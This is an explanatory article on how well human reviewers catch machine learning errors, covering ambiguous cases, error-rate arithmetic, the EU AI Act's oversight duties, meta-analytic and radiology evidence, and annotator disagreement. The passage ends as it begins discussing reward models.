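# Where human oversight of machine learning helps and fails: ambiguous cases, subtle errors, rare cases and bias

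## What human oversight is and what it is expected to do

Human oversight of machine learning means assigning people to watch an automated system and step in when it goes wrong. Machine learning software derives its rules from examples rather than following rules a programmer wrote, so even its makers cannot list in advance every case in which it will fail. For that reason, hospitals, employers, police forces and welfare offices that use such software often keep a person in the process. This arrangement is usually called *human in the loop*. The person labels the data the system learns from, or checks its outputs before or after they take effect.

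Opinions differ on how much human oversight achieves. Stryker, in the IBM explainer *What is human-in-the-loop?*, describes the goal as combining the efficiency of automation with the "precision, nuance and ethical reasoning of human oversight". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, is less confident. It warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that merely including a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. Deciding between these views requires knowing what the person does, at what point, and what would count as doing it well.

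### One hiring system, from data to decision

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by twenty researchers from computing, psychology, law and related fields, uses an imagined hiring system as an example. Applicants record video answers to interview questions. One part of the software transcribes the answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants and their responses, scores each new applicant's fit from 0 to 100 percent. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite to an in-person interview.

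People take part in this process before the software exists. A scoring model of this kind usually learns from a verdict on each earlier applicant, such as an interviewer's rating, and a person who supplies these verdicts is called an *annotator*. If the annotators favoured a certain way of speaking, later applicants who speak that way will tend to get higher scores.

Once the system is running, the hiring manager acts as a *reviewer*, someone who sees the machine's output on a case and can accept or change it. Replacing the output is an *override*. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, so the manager has to watch for good candidates who get low scores because of a bad microphone. A warning tool shows the manager the audio quality and the word error rate, which is the share of words that the software got wrong. When the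 transcript is too poor to use, the manager takes the task over from the machine, ignoring the score and judging the applicant independently. The manager has time to do this carefully, unlike a driver who has to take the wheel from a self-driving car.

Some faults show up only across many cases. For example, a lower average score for non-native speakers may be unfair, even though any one low score could be fair. In the example, a technician watches the totals over time on a dashboard that displays fairness measures and raises a warning when a benchmark goes out of bounds. A compliance officer judges whether the problems that colleagues report amount to unfair treatment. Either can stop the scoring software altogether. Gaube and colleagues call the manager's work real-time oversight, the technician's systemic oversight and the officer's compliance oversight. They divide oversight in a hospital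 in the same way. A radiologist corrects the report on one patient, while a clinical safety officer looks for drift, a gradual change in how well the software performs.

The hiring example has weaknesses even on paper. With many applicants and little time, the manager may not notice that a score is unusable. Writing down each person's responsibilities also revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other.

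### A working definition and three levels of success

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a "deliberate human activity" meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law indicates that they should. Because oversight is deliberate, somebody has to assign the role and train the person for it, so a colleague who happens to spot a mistake doesn't count. Oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe.

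The EDPS uses a narrower definition and concentrates on real-time oversight, because a person can then still act before the output takes effect. Neither definition really covers labelling, since an annotator is not watching a system in use. Advocates of the human in the loop do include it. Lasky (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop (HITL)*, a reference entry from the database company EBSCO, lists three jobs for people: labelling the training data, tuning the model, and validating its outputs. The wider definition matters because some of the benefits advocates promise, especially on bias, depend as much on the labels as on the review of outputs.

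According to Gaube and colleagues, oversight can succeed at three levels, each more demanding than the one before.

- **Handover.** The person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. This requires enough awareness of the situation to take control safely.
- **Error detection.** The system keeps producing outputs, some of them inadequate, and the person has to recognise those and decide whether to override them. Success depends on how detectable the errors are, on the person's ability to see them, and on whether the available remedy works.
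- **Synergy.** The person intervenes on wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, up to the point where person and machine together do better than either does alone. Another name for that last result is *complementarity*.

A hiring manager who discarded every score would catch all the bad ones but would not achieve synergy, because the good scores would go too and the software would contribute nothing. Yet advocates often promise synergy. Lasky writes that designs with a human in the loop frequently produce systems more powerful than fully automated or fully manual ones. The EDPS, however, includes the belief that combined systems work better in its list of flawed assumptions. Both are generalisations about measurable performance, and a study that supports handover or error detection does not show whether either is right.

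### Misses, false alarms and prevalence

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task in which the overseer collects cues until the evidence is strong enough to justify stepping in. The cues have to be available, and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. In the hiring example, a manager without the audio warning lacks the cue, a manager who never looks at the warning doesn't notice it, and a manager who takes a high word error rate for a sign of a poor candidate misinterprets it. To act on the evidence, the overseer then needs authority, skill, willingness and a remedy that is feasible in the time available.

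An overseer who is looking for something can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a failure to report something that is there, and a *false alarm* is a report of something that is not. What the overseer should report depends on whose work is being judged. Software that reads head scans checks for bleeding, while the radiologist who reviews its results also checks for the software's mistakes. A bleed that the software fails to report is the software's miss, and also the radiologist's if the radiologist doesn't catch it.

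*Prevalence* is the share of cases in a stream that contain what the reviewer is looking for. It has a large effect on the reviewer's work. As an invented example, suppose that each score is either right or wrong, and that the hiring manager flags 60 percent of the wrong scores and mistakenly flags 10 percent of the right ones.

| Of 1,000 scores | 100 are wrong (prevalence 10%) | 10 are wrong (prevalence 1%) |
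|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the manager flags them | 60 | 6 |
| Wrong, and the manager accepts them (misses) | 40 | 4 |
| Right, but the manager flags them (false alarms) | 90 | 99 |
| Right, and the manager accepts them | 810 | 891 |

The manager is equally skilled in both columns. When 10 percent of scores are wrong, 60 of the 150 flags, or two in five, point to a real error. When 1 percent are wrong, only 6 of the 105 flags do, or roughly one in eighteen. The manager could reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before flagging a score, but would then miss more of the wrong scores.

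Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. In the right-hand column, a manager who accepted every score without looking would be correct 99 percent of the time but would catch no errors. A useful study of reviewers therefore reports misses and false alarms separately, along with the prevalence of errors at which it measured them. The table is also based on the assumption that the manager is as good at spotting errors when they are rare as when they are common, which only an experiment can establish.

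### Four claims that evidence could refute

Improving decisions is only one reason to keep a person in the loop. The law review article *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) separates corrective roles from others, such as justifying decisions, protecting dignity and providing accountability. A person could fill one of these other roles without changing any outcome. The article divides the corrective roles into correcting errors, situations and bias, and researchers can count successes and failures in these roles. Four claims about these corrective roles are common.

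Human reviewers are expected to help with ambiguous cases because even advanced models, Stryker writes, "can struggle with ambiguity, bias or edge cases that deviate from their training data". The EDPS considers it overly optimistic to assume that machines do the structured work "while humans handle ambiguity, context, and nuance". A case is ambiguous when competent people with the same information could defend different answers. To be testable, the claim must be that human review brings the machine's decisions on such cases closer to an independent standard, such as a later outcome or the considered view of a panel. The claim is also doubtful if reviewers disagree so much that the result depends on who is on duty.

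Subtle errors are outputs that are wrong but look plausible. The vendor Careerflow claims in *How Human Review Prevents AI Models from Learning Bad Patterns* that automated tools cannot detect the "subtle hallucination patterns that human reviewers catch through domain knowledge and critical reading", but it gives no catch rate. (A hallucination is a fluent statement with no basis in fact.) In principle, a catch rate is easy to measure by planting known errors among sound outputs and counting how many the reviewers find. A good test also has the same kind of people do the task without seeing the machine's answer. They may do better than the reviewers, because seeing the answer can lead to *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong output or to overlook what it failed to flag.

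The standard term for rare cases is "edge cases", which Lasky defines as problems that occur at an extreme operating parameter. Software often handles them badly, so human intervention "may be critical in such scenarios". This involves two separate claims. The first is that people reliably find a known but uncommon thing, such as a bleed in a long run of normal scans. This is wrong if reviewers miss as many of these as the software does when the cases are as rare as they are in real work. The second is that people cope when a situation arises for which nobody prepared the software. This is wrong if the system does not hand over control, or if the person cannot take it in time.

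The claim about bias is the most ambitious. *Dataset bias* is a systematic difference between the data and the world or standard they are meant to represent. It can lead to a *disparity*, a difference between groups in the rate of some decision or error. Stryker holds that "an additional layer of human involvement can help identify and mitigate bias" in data and algorithms, but concedes that people can in some ways be more biased and error-prone than machines. Researchers can test the claim by comparing the disparity in the software's recommendations with the disparity in the final decisions on the same cases. If the disparity is no smaller after review, the reviewers have not corrected it. Researchers should choose the measure beforehand, since review could reduce the disparity in invitations to interview but increase the disparity in mistaken rejections.

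### What EU law requires

The European Union has written several of these expectations into its AI Act. The Act's strictest duties for permitted uses apply to "high-risk" systems, such as CV-sorting software for recruitment (European Commission, *AI Act*). The current text of Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee these systems while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights (European Commission, *Article 14*).

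The duty falls first on the *provider*, the company that develops the system. It must deliver the system to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it, in a form that lets overseers do five things. The hiring manager, for example, must be able to understand what the scoring software can and cannot do and watch for anomalies; remain aware of a possible tendency to over-rely on the scores, which the article calls automation bias; interpret a score correctly; disregard, override or reverse it; and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, the article also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This last rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

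Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, write that to their knowledge this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They see a mismatch between the duty to enable awareness of automation bias, which rests on the provider, and the bias itself, which occurs at the deployer. The deployer has a separate duty under Article 26 to choose overseers with the necessary skills and competence. They also expect enforcement to be hard, because proving that an overseer relied too heavily on the machine requires knowing what an unbiased decision would have been, which nobody knows for many decisions.

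Article 14 sets no share of errors that overseers must catch, and overseers who are aware of a bias can still fail to resist it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it an open challenge to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise automation bias at all. Gaube and colleagues, citing Ben Green's critique of oversight policies, warn that the mere presence of overseers may create an illusion of control.

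None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is 2 August 2028. A hiring system already on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the system is intended for use by public authorities, however, its provider and deployer have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

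## When adding a reviewer lowers the total number of errors

A reviewer's overrides correct some of the machine's errors but also change some right answers to wrong ones. Adding a reviewer lowers the total number of errors only if the corrections outnumber the new errors.

Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. The machine is wrong on a fraction e of the cases, and the reviewer leaves 1 − c of those errors in place. It is right on the other 1 − e, and the reviewer turns a share w of those into errors. The error rate after review is therefore

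e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

This is lower than e only if the errors removed, ce, exceed the errors added, (1 − e)w. Dividing both by 1 − e gives the break-even condition. Review helps only if

w < c·e/(1 − e)

A hypothetical reviewer corrects 40 percent of a machine's errors and changes 3 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, working first with a weak machine and then with a strong one.

| Of 1,000 cases | Machine wrong on 100 (e = 10%) | Machine wrong on 20 (e = 2%) |
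|---|---|---|
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 40 | 8 |
| Errors the reviewer leaves | 60 | 12 |
| Right answers the reviewer spoils | 27 | about 29 |
| Errors after review | 87 (8.7%) | about 41 (4.1%) |

The same reviewer reduces the weak machine's errors but doubles the strong machine's. With these values of c and w, the reviewer lowers the total number of errors only when the machine errs on more than about 7 percent of cases. To improve on the machine that errs on 2 percent of cases, the reviewer would have to make wrong fewer than about one in 120 of its right answers.

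A reviewer who catches most errors can still increase the total. The hiring manager in the earlier example flagged 60 percent of the wrong scores and 10 percent of the right ones. If every flag led to an override, and every override made a wrong score right or a right score wrong, the manager would leave 40 errors and add 90 in a set of 1,000 scores with 100 wrong. The total would rise from 100 to 130.

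The formula also suggests a fairly easy way to check whether review reduces errors. Review made no difference where the reviewer accepted the machine's answer, so an organisation needs to find the correct answers only for the cases the reviewer overrode. In a yes-or-no decision, review lowers the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. With more than two possible answers, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another, so spotting an error counts towards c only if the reviewer also finds the right answer.

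The example simplifies by holding the reviewer constant while the machine improves. A better machine may leave only the harder errors, so c falls. Reviewers may also come to trust the machine and override it less, which lowers both c and w. Values of c and w measured with an earlier version of the software may therefore not hold for the current one.

The formula also counts every error equally, which is often wrong. A missed cancer, for example, does far more harm than an unnecessary scan. If correcting one error is worth K spoiled answers, the condition becomes w < K·c·e/(1 − e). In the right-hand column, the reviewer corrects 8 errors and adds about 29, so review is worthwhile if K is above roughly 3.7. The formula leaves out the reviewer's time and roles other than correction, such as accountability, and it assumes that each case has a right answer.

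### Better than the person, or better than both

So far the comparison has been with the machine working alone. Many studies instead compare people who have the machine's help with people who don't, which can make the same result look very different. Suppose a person working alone errs on 10 percent of cases, the strong machine on 2 percent, and the two together on 4.1 percent. The person makes less than half as many errors with the machine's help, so the combination achieves *augmentation*, an improvement on the unaided person. It falls short of complementarity because it makes about twice as many errors as the machine alone.

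The largest body of evidence on both comparisons comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many studies. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the person alone, the machine alone and the two together, and kept 74 of 5,126 papers, with 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. They used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, to compare studies with different scales.

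Combinations of people and machines did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent CI −0.39 to −0.07). The second effect is small by convention, but it is the opposite of what advocates of combined systems promise. On average in these experiments, giving the whole task to the better of the two would have produced better results.

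The average combines gains and losses. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the machine (g = 0.46), but worse than the machine alone when the machine was stronger (g = −0.54). In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, so this is mostly evidence about reviewers in the sense used here.

Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the split. Both had the same interface, participant pool and machine accuracy.

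| Share of answers correct | Person alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The machine's error rate is 27 percent in both rows, so e cannot explain the difference. With the birds, people removed 17 more errors per 100 answers than they added, so they corrected at least 17 of the machine's 27. With the hotel reviews, they added four more than they removed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. This hypothesis is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

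Two popular remedies, showing people an explanation of the machine's output and showing them its confidence, made no significant difference on average. The kind of task did matter. Choosing among fixed options, which is what most reviewers do, produced losses (g = −0.27). Creating open-ended content such as text or images produced a gain (g = 0.19), but this estimate was based on only 34 effect sizes and was not significantly different from zero.

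Results varied greatly between studies, and sampling error accounts for only about 2 percent of that variation, so the average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular hospital or hiring office. The participants included doctors, students and online workers, often using software and tasks that the researchers had built for the experiment. The search left out studies that did not measure all three conditions, which excluded any task that a person or a machine cannot do alone. There were signs that journals were more likely to publish studies in which the machine helped people, so 0.64 may be too high. The comparison with whichever did better alone, the person or the machine, showed no such signs.

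The studies also end in mid-2023, before the current generation of AI models. Machines have since overtaken people on many more tasks. If the pattern in these studies still holds, adding a person would lower performance on those tasks too. It may not hold, because people may have learned to work with the newer systems, and those systems' failures may be easier or harder to spot.

### How radiologists used a machine that was better than most of them

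In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. CheXpert, which was trained on 224,316 X-rays, estimated the probability of each of several conditions from the image alone. Radiologists saw the X-ray by itself, with CheXpert's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Some read the same patient's X-ray with and without CheXpert's probabilities, and in one version of the experiment these readings were at least two weeks apart.

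Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists how likely each condition was and counted it as present if their average was above 50 percent. Accuracy here means agreement with that panel. Several other ways of defining the correct answer gave similar results.

The machine was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that a patient with a condition is given a higher probability of having it than a patient without it. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect reader. The machine scored 0.85, and a statistical model that combined its output with the radiologists' reports scored 0.88. The radiologists' judgment therefore contained useful information that the machine's output lacked, so combining the two could be more accurate than using either alone.

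With the machine's help, the radiologists' assessments moved about 18 percent closer to the machine's probabilities but, on average, no closer to the panel's assessments. The clinical history did bring them 4 percent closer to the panel's. The machine's help improved their assessments when its probability was very low and made them worse when its probability was in the uncertain middle range, and these effects cancelled out.

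To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who follows the laws of probability. Such a reasoner starts with the odds of disease from their own reading and multiplies them by a factor for the strength of the machine's evidence. In logarithms, this becomes a sum:

log odds after = b × (log strength of the machine's evidence) + d × (log odds from own reading)

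For the ideal reasoner, b and d are both 1. In the model that best fitted the radiologists' answers, d was 0.88 and b was only 0.26, which means they gave the machine's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. This is roughly the opposite of automation bias. By itself, it would be a fairly harmless mistake, because a person who updates too little still moves in the right direction. The machine's help should therefore have improved the radiologists' decisions a little and never made them worse.

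The harm came from the radiologists' second mistake: they acted as if the machine's output were independent of what they had seen themselves. Both look at the same image, so the radiologist has already seen much of what the machine detects. An ideal reasoner would consider only what the output adds, but the radiologists counted the shared evidence twice.

An invented example shows how this can push a judgment in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10 percent of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and estimates a 40 percent chance that the patient has the condition. The machine, which has processed the same shadow, puts the chance at 30 percent. Suppose also that 30 percent is low for the machine on X-rays that look like this to the radiologist, so the radiologist should lower the estimate to 35 percent. But 30 percent is well above the 10 percent rate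 among all patients, so a radiologist who treats the machine's figure as new evidence will raise the estimate instead. Giving that figure full weight would raise the estimate to 72 percent, and even a weight of 0.26 would raise it to about 49 percent.

The data show the same pattern. When the machine's probability was between 20 and 60 percent, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities than they did without it, whereas an ideal reasoner would have given lower ones. Of the models the researchers compared, only the one with double counting reproduced this.

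These estimates are averages, and 48 percent of the radiologists improved with the machine's help. The software was a research model from 2019, and the cases were not live. However, the participants were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had first read the same X-rays, so a lack of skill or effort probably does not explain the results. Given these habits, the best arrangement in the data was a form of deferral that sent most cases either to the machine alone or to a radiologist who did not see its output.

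### Why no simple rule for combining judgments is safe

Better training might stop the radiologists from double counting. But *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that even two parties who judge their own uncertainty perfectly cannot safely combine their answers if they know nothing else about each other. The theorem assumes that both parties are *calibrated*, which means, for example, that exactly 90 percent of the cases to which one of them gives a probability of 90 percent turn out positive. A fixed rule then turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no.

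One natural rule is to trust whichever estimate is more confident. Suppose a machine and a doctor each estimate the probability that each of 32 patients is ill, and 29 of them are.

| Patients | Actual condition | Machine | Doctor | Answer of the more confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Ill | 90% | 100% | Ill (right) |
| 3 | Healthy | 90% | 40% | Ill (wrong) |
| 2 | Ill | 100% | 40% | Ill (right) |

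The machine and the doctor are both calibrated. The machine gives a 90 percent chance of illness to 30 patients, of whom 27 are ill, and the doctor gives a 40 percent chance to five patients, of whom two are ill. Working alone, the machine would wrongly call three patients ill, and the doctor would wrongly call two patients healthy. The rule makes three errors. If 32 more patients are added with the roles of machine and doctor reversed, the machine and the doctor would each make five errors alone over all 64 patients, while the rule would make six, as would averaging their probabilities.

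The rule fails because the machine's 90 percent estimate is right for its 30 patients as a group, but none of the three patients the doctor has doubts about is ill. Calibrated confidence shows how often each party is right overall, but not how often it is right when the other disagrees. The radiologists who treated the machine's judgment as independent of their own ignored the same kind of information.

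Peng and colleagues prove that the problem affects every rule of this type. A rule that never does worse than the *less* accurate party must in effect always follow the same party, except that it may switch when the other party is completely certain. Any other rule will do worse than both parties in some situations, even if it does better than both in others.

The theorem is about what a rule can guarantee, not how often it fails in practice. It applies to yes-or-no answers, with all errors counted equally, and to rules that use only the two probabilities. One way around it is to keep records of what both parties said and what turned out to be true, which can show whom to trust in which cases. In the example, the records would show that patients with one probability of 90 percent and one of 40 percent are always healthy, and a rule that used this fact would make no errors. Another way is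 to combine independent judgments, which is why a majority of jurors can be more reliable than any one of them, but nobody can guarantee independence when a person and a machine study the same case.

The exception for certainty leaves a reviewer the modest job of overriding only obvious mistakes. In the error formula, a reviewer whose certainty is always justified has w = 0, so any correction lowers the total number of errors. However, 95 percent confidence is not enough for the guarantee, and people who feel certain are not always right. If a machine is wrong on 2 percent of cases and such a reviewer corrects 10 percent of those errors, spoiling one right answer in 490 would cancel the benefit.

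### When the machine is far ahead

On some diagnostic tasks, the gap between machine and physician is now much wider than it was in the X-ray experiment. Microsoft's system MAI-DxO coordinates several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an early account of the system, describes the benchmark used to test it. The physician or the AI starts with only some of the facts and refines a diagnosis step by step by asking questions and ordering tests, and the benchmark tracks what these would cost.

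According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 percent. The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) puts the number of hard cases at 304 and the score of physicians without references at 22 percent. It also reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the comparison left out the specialists or teams who would handle such difficult cases in a real hospital.

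These were simulations and did not establish any effect on patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. But researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston have also tested an OpenAI model on real cases from the hospital's emergency department, among other tasks. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

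If one of the generalists reviewed MAI-DxO's diagnoses and overrode the system at every disagreement, the error rate on the hard cases would rise from 17 percent to the physician's own 64 percent. A physician who never overrode the system would change nothing. Review can reduce errors only if the physician picks the right disagreements to act on. With the system's error rate e at 17 percent, a physician who corrected 30 percent of its errors would lower the total only by spoiling fewer than about 6 percent of its right answers.

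A reviewer could meet that standard. A system that is wrong in one hard case out of six makes many errors to correct, and noticing that a test result contradicts a proposed diagnosis may be easier than finding the diagnosis unaided. But the published scores compare physicians alone with the system alone, so c and w can't be calculated from them. The meta-analysis gives some reason for discouragement, because people who were worse than the machine at a task tended to lower its performance when they made the final decision.

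A lead of this size therefore weakens the general argument that adding a reviewer can only help. There is still a case for reviewers who have something the machine lacks. A specialist might have the necessary skill, and a physician at the bedside might have information the system never received, just as the X-ray software never received the clinical history. Vaccaro and colleagues add that a person may still be worth including alongside a more accurate machine if that person prevents rare but very serious errors. These arguments apply only to particular reviewers and particular kinds of error. Microsoft is now working with Beth Israel Deaconess on a study with real patients. To settle whether physicians should review the system's diagnoses, such a study would have to compare the system's results with and without review, and count both the right diagnoses that physicians overturned and the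 wrong ones they caught.

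## Ambiguous cases, and whether people agree on them

The error formula in the previous section assumes that each case has a right answer, but ambiguous cases may not have one. Whether ambiguity is a good reason to involve a person depends largely on whether people can settle such cases. Most of the evidence comes from annotators, because many datasets record several people's answers to the same item.

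### Four things called ambiguity

Sometimes the input is unclear. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) describe experiments in which annotators read medical sentences and chose the relation between two marked terms. One sentence was about people using DDT to control the insects that carry typhus during the Second World War, when antibiotics were in short supply. A reader who thinks hard may infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but this isn't stated outright, and the annotators disagreed. A person could help here by reading the sentence more carefully or asking the writer what they meant.

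A category can be vague even when the text is clear. Another sentence reported signs of a rare disease in kidney patients who had received a certain drug. Some annotators labelled the relation "cause" and others "side effect". They understood the sentence, but the boundary between the two labels was unclear. Rereading the sentence would not resolve this, so someone with authority over the labels has to write a better rule.

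People may also understand the responses fully and still disagree because they want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied datasets in which annotators compare two AI responses to the same request. In one example, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects the idea, and the other begins to list some ways. A person can judge whether the animal's welfare or the user's wish for an answer matters more, but studying the responses more closely will not prove that judgment correct.

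Finally, the deciding fact may be missing from the data. An X-ray can be consistent with two diseases, and a reviewer who knows the patient's history can tell which one the patient has.

One case can be ambiguous in several of these ways. Whether an online comment is toxic may depend on what the writer meant, where "toxic" begins, how much weight free expression deserves, and what the writer and recipient had said to each other before.

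### The argument that people resolve ambiguity

Spelled out, the argument for using people on such cases has four premises:

1. The machine does badly on ambiguous cases.
2. People who look at such a case converge on an answer.
3. Their answer is better than the machine's.
4. The ambiguous cases reach a person, whose answer then takes effect.

Advocates of human oversight usually argue that machines handle ambiguous cases badly, but they don't state their assumption that people would agree on those cases. If people don't agree, the outcome depends on which person reviews the case.

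Suppose 60 percent of qualified reviewers would answer yes to a particular case and 40 percent no, and an organisation picks its reviewers at random. Two reviewers both say yes with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both say no with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they agree 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for two coin tosses. A majority of three reviewers says yes about 65 percent of the time, which is the probability that all three say yes (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216) plus the probability that exactly two do (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432).

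| Reviewers who would give the more common answer | Two reviewers agree | A majority of three gives that answer | A majority of five gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 97% | 99% |
| 80% | 68% | 90% | 94% |
| 60% | 52% | 65% | 68% |

Voting works well when nearly everyone agrees and a few people make mistakes, but it helps little with the contested case. If the organisation sent that case to two separate panels of three, the panels would reach the same verdict only 54 percent of the time. Even a panel of 15 would choose the less common answer about one time in five. A larger panel makes the more common answer more likely to win, but does not show that it is right.

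The same arithmetic complicates any comparison between machines and people. Software that always gave the more common answer would match a randomly chosen reviewer 60 percent of the time, while a second reviewer would do so only 52 percent of the time. The software would score higher than the second reviewer even though it had learned only which answer is more common.

### From noise to human label variation

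For a long time, dataset builders could not easily tell how often people disagree like this. Aroyo and Welty report that often more than 90 percent of the examples in a dataset were each seen by only one annotator. The builders measured agreement on the rest, and took disagreement as a sign of poor work or poor instructions.

Aroyo and Welty collected many answers per sentence instead. The spread of answers still shifted between 10 and 20 annotators but settled at around 15 to 20. The spread was also informative, since a plain sentence about antibiotics as a treatment for typhus produced no disagreement, while the sentence about DDT produced a lot. Even the medical experts in one of Aroyo and Welty's tasks agreed on only 30 percent of the sentences. They proposed keeping the whole spread, which they called "crowd truth".

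Aroyo and Welty also made a much stronger claim, that truth is entirely relative outside mathematics. Their own examples count against it. When a sentence mentioned "the relationship" between haemophilia and a joint disease, medical experts labelled it as stating a cause because they knew that one causes the other. Lay annotators read the sentence more literally and did not label it that way. Aroyo and Welty considered the lay labels better for training a machine, which makes sense only if there is a fact about what the sentence expresses.

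Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) ran a more careful test in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. They used natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. If three dogs are on a pavement, for example, it follows that there is more than one dog. They drew 100 sentence pairs from each of five existing datasets and asked 50 people to rate each pair on a sliding scale from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". Removing unreliable raters left 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each.

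If disagreement were only noise around one true answer, the ratings of a pair should form a single bell curve. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings per pair and tested whether one curve or a mixture of several predicted them better. One curve was enough for most pairs, but about 20 percent had a second cluster of answers with more than a fifth of the weight, and it tended to reappear in the ratings set aside. In one such pair, people disagreed about whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully. Asking more people about such pairs would only measure the split more precisely.

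*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the current term for plausible variation between annotators who are giving their best judgment. Such variation can arise because the item is ambiguous, the annotators are unsure, they truly disagree, or several answers are correct. The term excludes annotation errors, such as slips of attention. Plank preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because the latter suggests that the views cannot all hold. Assuming a single correct label is reasonable for "Does this image contain a bird?" but often not for "Is this comment toxic?"

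The older habit persists. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed annotation research published between 2020 and 2025 and describe a "consensus trap", in which researchers treat human disagreement as technical noise because they assume a ground truth.

The opposite mistake is to treat every disagreement as legitimate. Linguists use the term *complement coercion* for phrases in which the reader has to supply an action, as in "she began the book". *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes an attempt to collect labels for such phrases. Annotators disagreed a great deal because they found it hard to imagine a scenario other than the first one that came to mind. Typically only one label was correct, so keeping all the answers would have preserved mistakes.

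### More information does not always bring people together

People can disagree more when they have more context. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed raters only a pair of words, then whole sentences, then a full paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. The researchers call the result exploratory, and longer texts are also more tiring to read, which could produce careless answers. But carelessness should scatter the answers rather than split them into distinct groups, and the answers also split more for sentences and paragraphs than for single words. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people share default readings of isolated words, while context gives each of them more to interpret.

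Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, ran a similar test with pictures. Five annotators judged whether a statement followed from a photograph's caption, and the same five later judged it against the photograph itself. Seeing the photograph reduced disagreement on 63 of the 225 items and increased it on 85, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had chosen items likely to be sensitive to the switch, so these proportions do not describe captions in general. Extra evidence can settle a case, but it does not do so reliably. In one example where it did, the annotators disagreed when they judged from the caption and all gave the same answer when they saw the photograph.

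The caption task also included real versions of the 60–40 case, since 39 of the 225 captions split people three to two. But five people are a small sample, and a yes-or-no item that splits the wider population 80 to 20 would still split five people three to two about a quarter of the time.

Annotators in these divided groups still felt fairly confident. On a scale from 1 to 6, their confidence averaged 4.7 on captions that split three to two and 5.4 on captions where all five agreed. This is a problem for the premise that ambiguous cases reach the right person and are handled suitably. A reviewer working alone sees one reading, feels fairly confident of it and may not realize that the next reviewer would decide the other way.

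### Disagreement about which AI response is better

Chatbot developers rely heavily on human judgments that are especially open to dispute. Annotators choose between two responses, and a *reward model* learns from their choices to score new responses. The developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well.

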